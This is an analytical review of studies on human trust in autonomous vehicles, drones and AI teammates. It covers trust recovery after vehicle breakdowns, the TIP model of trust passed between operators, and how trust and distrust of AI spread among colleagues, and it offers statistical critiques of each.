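| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1's trust in own vehicle | 6.23 | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
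| Blue 1's trust in team | 6.50 | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Blue 2's trust in own vehicle | 6.55 | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |
| Blue 2's trust in team | 6.36 | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.41 | 6.50 | 6.59 |

In phase 3, trust in the vehicle across both roles was significantly lower than in phases 1, 2 and 5. It was also lower than trust in the team, the other operator and the coordinator. This gap remained in phase 4, but by phase 5 trust in the vehicle had returned to about its original level. A smaller dip in phase 6 was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Team trust did not change significantly over the six phases (p = .111).

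Trust in a machine teammate does not always recover. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) found that trust in an autonomous agent fell over time in a simulated drone-flying task, even though the vehicle operators had two phases without a major breakdown to regain confidence.

### Whose vehicle had broken down

In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down in phase 3 belonged to Blue 2. Blue 1's trust in "my RCV" fell more from phase 2 (1.19 points) than Blue 2's did (0.81 points), even though most Blue 1 operators had a working vehicle.

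The researchers suggest that the robotic vehicle as a whole may have seemed less reliable because Blue 1's vehicle had to go out of its way to help the broken one. This could mean that Blue 1 disliked the interruption, or that Blue 1 concluded from Blue 2's breakdown that vehicles of this type are unreliable. The second would be contagion between similar aids, which is fairly sensible when two machines are of the same type. Asking each operator to rate both vehicles would help separate the two explanations.

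The four teams in which Blue 1's own vehicle broke down could also have had a large effect on the mean. If all four operators had dropped their ratings from 7 to 1, that alone would have lowered the mean by 1.09 points. Such an extreme reaction is unlikely, since Blue 2's mean stayed at 5.64 even though most Blue 2 operators had a broken vehicle. Separate averages for operators with broken and working vehicles would show how large the effect was.

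The researchers also conclude that only Blue 1 lost trust in the vehicle, but their evidence is weak. Blue 1's ratings of the vehicle, the team and the two colleagues differed significantly from one another, while Blue 2's did not. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. A direct test of whether the pattern of ratings over the phases depended on the operator's role showed no significant effect.

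### How firmly the ratings show stable team trust

A p-value of .111 means that if team trust had stayed constant, an experiment like this would show at least this much variation about 11% of the time. The evidence is too weak to establish that trust changed, but it does not rule out a change. The test also covered all six phases together, so it did not test specifically for the drop one would expect in phase 3.

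We can estimate how much team trust should have fallen by assuming that each operator's trust in the team is the average of their trust in the vehicle, the other operator and the coordinator. The published means then give the following predictions.

| Change from phase 2 to phase 3 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in own vehicle | −1.19 | −0.81 |
| Predicted change in team trust | −0.48 | −0.26 |
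| Actual change in team trust | −0.05 | −0.18 |

Blue 1's team trust barely moved, which supports the researchers' view that team trust is more than the sum of trust in the members. Blue 2's team trust fell by most of the amount that simple averaging predicts, so averaging could explain the drop. With only 22 people in each role and no confidence intervals for these changes, the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect of the vehicle on team trust.

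The type of fault may also have protected team trust. The researchers predicted that this trust would hold up as long as the mission succeeded, and team members could overcome the phase 3 breakdown by helping each other. Operators who received help had good reason to rate the team highly. A fault that made the mission fail would be a harder test of team trust.

The ratings measure trust rather than reliance, despite their wording. The operators had no other vehicle to switch to, and the experiment did not compare how often they acted on the infantry alerts before and after the breakdowns. The faults affected the vehicles' movement and vision, so an operator could have expected another breakdown and still believed every alert. The results are therefore better evidence about trust in equipment than about when people accept a machine's advice.

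The participants had never worked together, and only two reported military experience. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes the use of team trust measures in a more realistic setting, with crews who took part in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020.

### The weakest component and trust that is good enough

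*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* adopts the working hypothesis that system-wide trust is limited by its weakest component, where "system-wide" refers to trust across the whole team rather than to an operator who pools several aids. If the hypothesis is about ratings, the vehicle experiment is evidence against it. In phase 3, Blue 1's mean rating was 6.50 for the team and 4.95 for the vehicle, so at least some operators trusted the team more than its least trusted member.

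But the hypothesis is mainly about whether a team has enough trust to carry out its mission, which a questionnaire does not show. Whether the weakest member limits the team also depends on how the team divides the work. Suppose a task needs a vehicle, an operator and a coordinator, who independently do their parts correctly 60%, 90% and 90% of the time. The task then succeeds about 49% of the time, which is below the weakest member's 60%. If instead either of two vehicles can do the task alone, with independent success rates of 60% and 90%, at least one will succeed 96% of the time. A crew with a spare vehicle can therefore reasonably trust the team more than its less reliable vehicle.

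The paper's alternative is to require only enough trust among the members that an action needs. It calls this satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. Each member estimates three things about a teammate:

- capability: whether the teammate is suited to the task in this situation
- predictability: whether its actions fit the situation and the team's goals
- integrity: whether it acts to support the team and keeps to the agreed principles

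In the proposed test, two robots and a person search an area together while a second person coordinates from elsewhere. Suppose the person in the field wants robot 1 to check a room for radiation, a task that requires a trust level of 0.7. The person trusts robot 1 at 0.8 and robot 2 at 0.4. Under the weakest-component rule, trust in the team is at most 0.4, so the search stops. Under the satisficing rule, the search continues because robot 2 has no part in the radiation check.

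Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, add that the amount of trust required changes during a mission. Letting a drone fly alone near civilians would take much more trust than letting a slow rover map an empty building alone. When trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, for instance with an explanation or an apology, or lower the requirement by giving a person more control over the robot. If a drone needs a trust level of 0.9 to fly alone but only 0.5 under manual control, an operator who trusts it at 0.6 can take the controls and carry on, relying less on the automation even though their trust in it hasn't changed.

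Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep two sets of estimates, one of how much it trusts its teammates and one of how much they trust it. Signs of falling trust in the robot would include fewer delegated tasks, closer monitoring and more manual overrides. These signs are ambiguous because an operator who trusts the robot may still override it after learning something its sensors cannot detect.

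Treating the required level of trust as a target is also risky, because the mission may require more trust than the robot deserves. If a robot succeeds at a task only 60% of the time, persuading the crew to trust it at 0.9 would encourage over-reliance. Webb and Hunt include ways to lower excessive trust, such as warnings about the robot's limits, but the team needs good evidence of how well the robot performs to decide whether to raise or lower trust.

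The framework is still an outline, and the evidence for its parts is limited. In an experiment that Webb and Hunt describe, 22 participants each worked with two wheeled robots in an area of about 200 square metres. The researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots, and one participant complained that in a real gas leak, "I'd be dead". Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most, but the correlation does not show whether trust improves coordination or good coordination builds trust. Webb and Hunt plan to let participants choose between delegating a task to a robot and doing it themselves, which would measure reliance directly.

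Managing trust may also do little to improve a team's performance. In an experiment listed beside *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming* in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 30 three-member teams flew a simulated drone. In each team, a confederate played an autonomous agent. Training that emphasised the agent's shortcomings made reported trust in it more robust over time, but these teams performed no better than a control group. Teams trained to exchange information at the right time photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures.

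### Teams of two and three with an AI member

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, tested whether people trust a team less when one member is an AI. Their first experiment had 247 two-member teams, each with a designer and a software developer. The second had 106 three-member teams, which also included a marketing expert. Participants, recruited at universities, chose the features of a fitness app and communicated only by text. Each had information the others lacked, and the team scored better if it used everyone's.

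In about half the teams, the developer was presented as an AI but was played by another participant. All developers practised writing short, factual messages without emotion so that their style would be similar in both kinds of team.

Georganta and Ulfert distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on a teammate's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on emotional closeness. The table gives the human teammates' mean ratings of the developer on a five-point scale.

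| | Two members, AI developer | Two members, human developer | Three members, AI developer | Three members, human developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |

Only the difference in cognitive trust in the two-member teams was statistically significant. Designers in these teams also considered the AI less trustworthy and identified less with the team. Their trust in the team as a whole was 3.80 with an AI and 4.00 with a human, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .061). The paper's table of correlations marks the same relationship as significant, so this result is best treated as unsettled. In the three-member teams, having an AI made no detectable difference to team trust.

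Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person paired with an AI may struggle to see the pair as a group, and that this changes when the team includes more humans. The experiments do not establish that team size was the cause, because they were separate studies and the second also drew participants from another university. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 points in pairs and 0.02 in threes. These gaps differ by 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.59 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The effect of an AI teammate may therefore have been the same in pairs and threes.

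Doubts about machines may not fully explain the gap in pairs either. Participants who played the AI also trusted their partner less than human developers did, although they knew the partner was human. Perhaps the pretence made the conversation more awkward for both.

In the three-member teams, members who trusted their teammates more after the first half of the task trusted the team more at the end. In the vehicle experiment, trust in a machine fell while team trust stayed about the same. Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Georganta and Ulfert compared teams with one another, and teams whose members give generous ratings will score high on both measures. The vehicle experiment followed the same operators over time, and a single breakdown can lower one of their ratings without changing the others.

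Georganta and Ulfert define team trust as a shared state, and they calculated it by averaging the ratings of the two members who were not developers. Only about 11% of the variation in these ratings was between teams, and this was not statistically significant, so two people in the same team agreed little more than two people from different teams. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (2023), the US Army researchers Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues describe software that also combines individual scores into a team score. It keeps each person's trust in the team and in each teammate as well, so users can check whether the members agree.

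The team's score on the app task is a rough measure of reliance, because designers who ignored the developer's information would have chosen worse features. Two-member teams averaged 13.82 with an AI developer and 13.91 with a human one, a difference easily explained by chance. The designers' lower cognitive trust in the AI therefore did not noticeably stop them from using its information.

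## Two operators who share two drones: a mathematical model of trust passed between people

Operators who take turns with the same machines can learn about each machine from one another. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) present Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP), a mathematical model of this process. They intended it for organisations whose small groups split up and re-form as the work changes, so that an operator often has to judge a drone that a colleague used last. The model combines direct experience from working with a machine and indirect experience from a teammate's opinion of it.

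### Trust as a running count of good and bad experience

The model describes each operator's trust in each machine with two positive numbers, α for good experience and β for bad. The expected level of trust is the good share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

An operator with α = 6 and β = 4 has an expected trust of 0.60. The starting values of α and β represent what the operator believed before using the machine.

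The two numbers also define a Beta distribution, which assigns probabilities to values between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues treat each trust rating as a random draw from this distribution, because a person can feel the same way twice and mark different points on the scale. With α = 6 and β = 4, ratings have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. With α = 60 and β = 40, the mean is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.05, so in the model, ratings become steadier as experience accumulates.

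After each session with a drone, the operator's experience changes as follows:

new α = old α + *s* × share of the drone's answers that were right

new β = old β + *f* × share of the drone's answers that were wrong

The numbers *s* and *f* describe how strongly a particular operator reacts to success and failure. If *s* = 1, *f* = 2 and the drone gets nine out of ten answers right, then α rises from 6 to 6.9 and β from 4 to 4.2, which raises trust from 0.6 to 0.62. An operator who started with α = 60 and β = 40 would end the same session at 0.602, because trust levels off with experience.

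However, these equations give old experience as much weight as new. If a drone is right 90% of the time for 50 sessions, an operator with *s* = *f* = 1 has about α = 45 and β = 5. If a fault then cuts the drone's accuracy to 20%, the operator's trust will take 67 sessions to fall below 0.5. In Gao and Lee's model of a plant operator, where recent experience counts for more, trust fell from 0.9 to 0.38 after two faulty trials. Guo and colleagues tested TIP with drones whose accuracy stayed constant, so their experiment could not reveal this weakness.

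### Adding a teammate's opinion

When a teammate reports a higher opinion of the drone than the operator's own, the operator gains good experience:

new α = old α + *c* × trust in the teammate × (teammate's opinion − own opinion)

When the teammate's opinion is lower, the operator adds the corresponding amount to β instead. The coefficient *c* describes how strongly the operator reacts to reports, and it can differ between favourable and unfavourable reports. Each operator therefore has six numbers for each drone: two starting values, two reactions to direct experience and two reactions to reports.

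In the next table, the operator starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and *c* is 5 in both directions. The model uses people's actual ratings, but this example uses expected values for simplicity.

| Trust in teammate | Teammate's opinion of the drone | Amount added | Operator's new trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 to α | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 to β | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 to α | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | nothing | 0.60 |

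In the first row, for example, the amount is 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.2, and the new trust is 7.2 / 11.2 = 0.64. The unfavourable report in the second row is just as far from the operator's opinion, but it moves trust by 0.06 instead of 0.04. The operator has less bad experience than good, so adding the same amount to the bad side changes the proportions more. This effect is separate from people's stronger reactions to failure, which the model can represent with a larger coefficient.

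The third row avoids the earlier problem with multiplying trust along a path through the network, because doubt about the colleague only makes the operator's adjustment smaller.

When an operator has very little experience, the rule can have the odd effect of making them more favourable than the teammate whose opinion they hear. For example, an operator with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 who hears an opinion of 0.7 from the same trusted teammate would move from 0.50 to 0.72. This happens whenever *c* × trust in the teammate × (1 − the reported opinion) exceeds the operator's total experience, α + β.

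Guo and colleagues drew on reputation systems for online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers must decide whether to trust sellers they have never dealt with. Some of these systems store a single public score for each seller. In others, buyers keep their own scores and pass them on, so each buyer needs a rule for using someone else's score. In FIRE, one such system, reputation based on other buyers' scores is called "witness reputation". Another, the Beta reputation system, represents an opinion as three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

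TIP uses one number instead, because Guo and colleagues think that tracking several would burden operators. As a result, a report does not include how much evidence supports it. A teammate who has used the drone once and a teammate who has used it 50 times may both report 0.9, and an operator who trusts them equally will adjust their own trust by the same amount in response to either report. An operator could make up for this by trusting the more experienced teammate more, but the model has no rule for this because it takes trust in the teammate as given.

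### What the convergence proof covers

Guo and colleagues prove that if two operators keep taking turns with a drone and reporting their opinions, each operator's trust in the drone approaches a fixed value. The proof assumes that the drone performs equally well every time, that each operator's trust in the other stays constant, and that the turns follow a fixed pattern. Under these conditions, the chance that an operator's rating differs from that value by more than any chosen margin shrinks towards zero.

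That value need not equal the drone's reliability. For an operator who learns only from direct experience, it is

settled trust = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the drone's reliability. The result equals *r* only if the operator gives successes and failures equal weight. An operator who gives failures three times as much weight will settle at 0.75 for a drone that is right 90% of the time and at 0.33 for one that is right 60% of the time.

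The two operators also don't have to end up agreeing. The next table shows Guo and colleagues' equations applied to a drone that is right 60% of the time. The operators alternate sessions and trust each other at 0.8. Both have a report coefficient of 5 and *s* = 1.

| | Settled trust without reports | Settled trust with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A, who weighs failures and successes equally | 0.60 | 0.48 |
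| Operator B, who gives failures three times the weight | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Reports narrow the gap between the operators' trust ratings from 0.27 to 0.06. If 0.60 is the right rating for this drone, B's trust becomes better calibrated and A's becomes worse. The proof shows that opinions stabilise, but it doesn't show that talking makes them more accurate.

The theorem implies that if only one operator ever uses the drone, the other's opinion of it converges to the first operator's. The second operator's trust in the first, if above zero, affects only how long this takes. Suppose an operator with α = 6 and β = 4 keeps hearing an opinion of 0.9. Their trust in the drone reaches 0.8 after 15 reports if they trust the teammate at 0.8, and after about 60 if they trust the teammate at 0.2. But someone who thinks a colleague is a poor judge of drones would probably stop listening long before hearing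 60 reports. A more plausible rule would limit how far a distrusted source can move an opinion.

### The experiment with 15 pairs

To test the model, Guo and colleagues recruited 30 people and paired them. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one of two drones, assigned at random. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%. Each session covered ten locations with four camera views each. At each location, the drone highlighted any view in which it detected a threat, and the participant had three seconds to click "Danger" if any view contained a threat or "Clear" if none did.

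At the end of the session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone from 0 to 1, and the computer passed the rating to their teammate. The teammate then rated the same drone without seeing its score for that session. Finally, participants rated their trust in each other, based on how accurately the other person rated the drones.

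Each participant received $15, plus up to $10 if the pair's average accuracy exceeded 70%. The researchers told them that honest ratings would help their teammate and could increase the bonus. The model assumes truthful reporting, which was reasonable to expect under these conditions. Guo and colleagues accept that opinions would be less likely to converge quickly if one person had a reason to cheat.

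| | 90% drone | 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust at the start | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average trust at the end | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gap between teammates at the start | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gap between teammates at the end | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gap between people in different teams at the start | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Gap between people in different teams at the end | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On average, participants learned which drone was better. If failures have about 1.8 times the weight of successes, the formula for settled trust gives 0.83 for the better drone and 0.45 for the worse one, and participants' final ratings are close to these values. This is a rough check because it treats all participants as one average person and assumes their trust had settled by the last session.

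Teammates' levels of trust also ended up much closer to each other than to those of people in other teams. Guo and colleagues argue that without reports, teammates would have differed as much as people in different teams, so the result is evidence that trust passed between them. The argument is sound, but the procedure made some agreement very likely. Participants saw their teammate's rating on the screen just before giving their own, and were instructed to use it to update their trust. The experiment is good evidence that people use a colleague's opinion when they see it on a screen and are asked to use it. It does not show how often operators would ask for such an opinion, offer one, or remember it an hour later.

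The figures for the 60% drone also show that teammates can agree without being accurate. Teammates differed in trust by only 0.07, but people in different teams differed by 0.22, although every team's drone had the same underlying accuracy. Some pairs must therefore have agreed on a level of trust that other pairs would have considered clearly wrong.

### How much the reports explain

Guo and colleagues fitted the model to each participant's ratings of each drone. They also fitted two simpler versions, one that ignored reports and one that ignored direct experience. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance between the model's values and the actual ratings, with extra weight on large errors.

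| | 90% drone | 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience and reports | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Reports only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

The full model fitted significantly better than either simpler version, and the version using only direct experience fitted better than the one using only reports. Guo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on direct experience but that indirect experience is also vital.

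The full model was almost guaranteed to fit better, however. The version without reports is the full model with both report coefficients set to zero, and Guo and colleagues calculated these errors on the same ratings they had used to choose the coefficients. The full model has six adjustable numbers to describe 16 ratings, while the simpler one has four, and extra coefficients usually reduce the error even if they represent nothing real.

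The drop in error looks too large to come from flexibility alone. In an ordinary regression with 16 observations, adding two useless coefficients to a model with four reduces the typical error by about 9%. The actual reductions were 33% for the better drone and 23% for the worse one. TIP is not an ordinary regression, so this is only a rough benchmark.

The full model had another advantage because it calculates the effect of a report from the teammate's latest rating and the participant's own previous rating, while the version without reports uses neither. People's ratings probably resemble their own previous ones, so some of the improvement may come from including the participant's previous rating. A useful third comparison would be a model that predicts the same rating as last time.

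Guo and colleagues also tested the model on ratings they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to the initial ratings and those from the first eight sessions, then estimated the last seven. The errors were 0.052 for the better drone and 0.077 for the worse one, slightly smaller than in the main analysis. This makes simple overfitting less likely, but they give no corresponding errors for the model without reports. Trust had also become fairly stable by then, so even a crude method might have been accurate.

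That test provides little evidence about reports, because the method replaces missing ratings, including the teammate's, with the last known ones. The estimates for the last seven sessions therefore used the drones' new scores but no new opinions from the teammate.

The results also provide little evidence for multiplying by trust in the teammate in the equation. Each participant has their own report coefficients, so a coefficient of 5 with trust of 0.8 has the same effect as a coefficient of 8 with trust of 0.5. Only changes in trust during the experiment could distinguish these cases. Refitting the model without trust in the teammate would show whether it contributes anything. The journal version, Guo, Yang and Shi (2024), in *TIP*, uses the same 15 pairs, so it is not a second test.

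### Friends and strangers

*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) later tested the role of trust between teammates more directly by comparing pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. Its 64 participants looked for threats over 15 sessions with two drones, one more reliable than the other. They saw the drones' suggestions but made the final decisions themselves.

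In both groups, teammates passed their opinions of the drones to each other. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but the amount of trust in the drones that teammates passed on did not differ significantly between the groups.

TIP does not easily explain this result. If friends trust each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.6, the model adds 1.5 times as much experience for friends as for strangers for the same difference of opinion, unless friends also have lower report coefficients. Perhaps trust in a friend mostly concerns loyalty or honesty, which has little to do with whether the friend can judge a drone. The model would then need a separate measure of trust in the teammate's judgement. Guo and colleagues collected something close to this by asking participants to rate how accurately the teammate assessed the drones.

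The difference may also have been too small for the study to detect, since 64 people make only 32 pairs and pairs vary a great deal. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that friends influence each other's trust in machines much more than strangers do, but they do not rule out a smaller difference.

### When an opinion returns to its source

Operators who exchange opinions repeatedly can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose operator A has used a drone and has α = 6 and β = 4. Operator B has never used it but has a high opinion of drones in general, with α = 9 and β = 1. Neither uses the drone from then on. In each exchange, B gives an opinion, A adjusts and replies, and B adjusts. Each trusts the other at 0.8 and has a report coefficient of 5.

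| | A's trust in the drone | B's trust in the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After one exchange | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| After two exchanges | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| After three exchanges | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| After many exchanges | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B had no evidence about this drone at the start and has learned about it only from A. Yet B's original assumption affects A's opinion again in every exchange. A's total experience, α + β, also grows from 10 to about 13, as if A had spent more time with the drone, so A will react less to the drone's next failure.

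An operator's own opinion can return through a colleague in the same way. Suppose A has a bad first session, rates the drone 0.4 and persuades B, who has never used it. Several good sessions then raise A's trust to 0.60, again with α = 6 and β = 4. If B now repeats the 0.4 rating to A, A's trust falls to 0.56. A has counted the bad session twice, once directly and once through B. This is the correlation neglect described earlier, except that the overlapping evidence comes from a colleague instead of a machine.

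The TIP rule offers partial protection because a report has no effect when it matches the operator's own opinion. If B echoes A's current view, A does not become more certain. However, real confirmation has no effect either. If B had separately used the drone for 50 sessions and reached the same conclusion, A would have good reason to be more confident, but the model would not change A's α or β.

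In Guo and colleagues' experiment, participants shared a rating of a drone only after working with it, so each rating could contain new evidence. But it also reflected whatever they had heard from their teammate in earlier sessions, and the recipient could not tell the two apart.

Operators could avoid much of this problem by exchanging results instead of opinions. If each participant had passed on the drone's score, such as "six out of ten", the pair could have added up the scores without counting any session twice. By the end, each person had seen an average of about 75 decisions from each drone, over seven or eight sessions, and the pair together had seen all 150. For the 60% drone, combining the scores would reduce the standard error of an accuracy estimate from about 5.7 percentage points to 4. The benefit would be greater at the beginning, when each participant had used only one of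 the drones. But outside the laboratory, operators often have no score to share because nobody has told them which of the machine's answers were correct.

### From shared opinions to reliance and task allocation

Guo and colleagues' published results cover the trust ratings, not how often participants accepted the drones' alerts. The two could easily differ in this task. A participant with little trust in a drone might still click "Danger" when it highlighted a view, because they had only three seconds to check four views. Another might rate the drone highly but rely more on their own judgment.

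The single-operator model by Gao and Lee shows how a report could change trust but not reliance. An operator in that model switches to automatic control only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than a threshold, which was 0.27 in the earlier example. If an operator in manual control has self-confidence of 0.50 and trust in the aid of 0.60, the favourable report from the first worked example raises trust to 0.64. The difference is then only 0.14, so the operator stays in manual control. If total experience is the same but trust starts at 0.76, the same report raises trust by just 0.01, but this is enough to cross the threshold and the operator switches to automatic control.

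Gao, Lee and Zhang (2006) had already modelled reliance on automation together with cooperation between operators who each have their own automation. In that arrangement, one operator's reliance can change the other's, even if neither uses the other's machine or says anything about the automation. For example, suppose two operators run successive stages of a production line, and the first leaves a faulty controller switched on. The second then receives poor material and may have to take over from their own controller, even though it works properly.

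Guo and colleagues describe TIP as, to the best of their knowledge, the first mathematical framework for modelling trust in teams of several people and several robots. Given the 2006 model, that claim is safest if limited to how people pass on trust in robots they share.

Trust scores may also help in assigning jobs to robots. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, compared four models of trust with a baseline that ignored it. One was the Beta model that Guo and Yang had developed for a single operator, before TIP added reports. Another was a new model in which trust rises when a robot does better than expected and falls when it does worse. A robot that scores 90% would gain trust if people expected 70% and lose it if they expected 95%. In the Beta model, the same score adds the same experience whatever the operator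 expected.

The comparison used only simulated humans, drones and ground robots, which visited ten points on a map 100 metres square. A learning algorithm chose each agent's actions based partly on that agent's current level of trust. Taking trust into account generally improved task allocation more in teams of ten humans and ten robots than in smaller teams, and no single model was best for every purpose.

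The greater benefit of trust may come from the difficult terrain rather than from team size. In the conditions that the paper lists, the team of two humans and two robots worked on flat ground, the team of five and five on rough ground, and the team of ten and ten among dense obstacles. No real people took part, so the simulation tests whether a trust score is useful to a scheduling program, not whether it matches anyone's opinion of a robot.

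Obi and colleagues combine several people's opinions of a robot by averaging them. This gives a newcomer's first impression as much influence as an experienced operator's judgement. Suppose one operator has α = 45 and β = 5 after long use of a robot, while another has α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 after a brief look. Their levels of trust are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Adding their α and β values instead gives 45.3 / 51, or 0.89, because the experienced operator's evidence then counts for more. But the sum is fair only if the two have not already exchanged opinions, since each operator's numbers would otherwise include some of the other's experience.

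## Colleagues who praise or fault the AI: how trust and distrust spread within and between teams

In the drone experiment by Guo and colleagues, a computer passed each operator's rating to a teammate as a number. At work, people more often hear about a machine in conversation, when a colleague praises it, complains about it or warns a newcomer to check its answers. Researchers also call it contagion when such talk changes the listener's trust. The word fits less well here than when a person's distrust of one machine spreads to another, because a colleague who has used an AI may know something about it that the listener does not.

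The National Academies committee thought that gossip and reputation may matter more as AI systems take on more autonomous roles. Research on this is recent, and much of it comes from one group, which includes Wen Duan and Nathan McNeese at Clemson University. The group's work includes *The spread of trust and distrust in human-AI teams* (Zhou, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and the interviews and linked-team experiment described below. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies from separate laboratories.

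### When a teammate's trust predicts one's own

*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025) examined whether an employee's trust in an AI teammate depends on how a human teammate regards it. The first study, an online experiment, measured how trustworthy people with work experience considered an AI without a physical body. The second, an observational study, measured trust behaviour towards an embodied AI and gave participants an incentive to choose well.

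In both studies, the human teammate's view of the AI strongly predicted the participant's. The second result is more relevant to reliance because it concerns what people did, while the first concerns only what they thought of the AI. However, trusting an AI teammate can involve more than accepting its recommendations.

An observational study can find that teammates agree about an AI even when neither has influenced the other. Suppose half the pairs work with an AI that performs well and half with one that performs badly, and everyone judges the AI only by what they see it do. Each person's trust will then predict their teammate's, even if the two never talk.

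The relationship vanished when participants considered their human teammate less trustworthy, which makes it less likely that shared experience is the whole explanation. If people had agreed only because they had watched the same machine, those who doubted their teammate should have agreed just as often. But disagreement about the AI could also have caused the doubt, since people may lose respect for a teammate who depends on an AI they consider useless. An experiment can rule this out by fixing the teammate's opinion in advance, so it helps that the online experiment and the observational study gave similar results.

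The finding is evidence against one part of the TIP model described earlier, in which even a barely trusted colleague persuades the operator after enough reports. It also seems to conflict with *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams*, in which friends trusted each other more than strangers did but did not pass on significantly more trust in the drones.

A trust threshold could reconcile the two studies. Suppose people listen to any colleague they trust above 0.5 and ignore the rest. A friend trusted at 0.9 and a stranger trusted at 0.6 would then have the same influence, while a colleague trusted at 0.3 would have none. This is only a conjecture, but an experiment could test it by giving the same message to people with low, moderate and high trust in the messenger.

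### Why people adopt a colleague's view

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how they perceived and reacted to a teammate who spread trust or distrust in an AI teammate. The teammate spreading it could be a human or another AI.

The interviews suggest that trust or distrust of an AI can spread more readily when the person expressing it is seen as trustworthy, through both social and cognitive processes. This agrees with what Erengin and colleagues found using other methods. Interviews are good for learning what kinds of reasons people give, but they cannot establish how large the effect is. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. For example, someone who says they distrusted an AI because its replies were slow may have noticed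 the delay only after a colleague complained about it.

Opinions of the AI may spread between colleagues through three mechanisms. The first is information, where a listener who thinks a colleague knows the AI better has a good reason to move towards that colleague's opinion. The second is conformity, where the listener adopts the opinion, or at least expresses it, to fit in with the team. The third is in-group favouritism, where the listener gives a teammate's opinion extra credit because they belong to the same team.

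These mechanisms can produce the same change in a trust rating, but they should respond differently when circumstances change.

| Change in circumstances | Information | Conformity | Favour for one's own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague turns out never to have used the AI | Influence disappears | Little change | Little change |
| The listener can rate the AI in private | Little change | Influence shrinks | Little change |
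| An equally experienced colleague from another team gives the same opinion | Little change | Influence probably shrinks | Influence shrinks |

The difference also matters for reliance. Someone who has learned from a colleague that an AI often misreads maps should rate it lower and check its map readings more often, but a person who just wants to fit in might call the AI useless in front of the team and keep using it in private. Ratings collected during a team discussion could therefore show opinions spreading with no effect on decisions.

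### Two teams with an AI in each

Organisations often have several teams working towards the same goal. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations*, an earlier theoretical paper, calls a set of linked teams a constellation and proposes five research questions about how trust spreads within and across them. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then ran a laboratory experiment with two linked teams, reported in *If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To*. Each team had two humans and one AI, and the study's 40 participants were in different parts of the United States.

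The teams carried out simulated reconnaissance with remotely piloted aircraft. In the version that members of the group had described earlier, a navigator plans the route, a pilot sets the aircraft's speed and height, and a third person photographs the targets. The three communicate by text chat. An experimenter can secretly play an AI pilot or navigator.

Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. People developed trust or distrust within a team by interacting directly with the AI, but between teams they were more vulnerable to distrust spread by word of mouth.

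We would expect this difference if people weigh a colleague's remark against everything else they know. Suppose two listeners start with a trust of 0.75 in the AI, weighted as four observations. A colleague then reports a trust of 0.25, also weighted as four observations. A listener who has never worked with the AI ends at (3 + 1) / 8 = 0.50. A listener who has also seen it succeed 15 times out of 20 ends at (3 + 15 + 1) / 28 = 0.68. The same remark lowers trust by 0.25 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

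Participants also favoured their own team and were biased against the other, both in how much they trusted whoever had spread the trust or distrust and in how much they trusted the team. An outsider's distrust still had a strong influence, which may seem odd if people discount what outsiders tell them.

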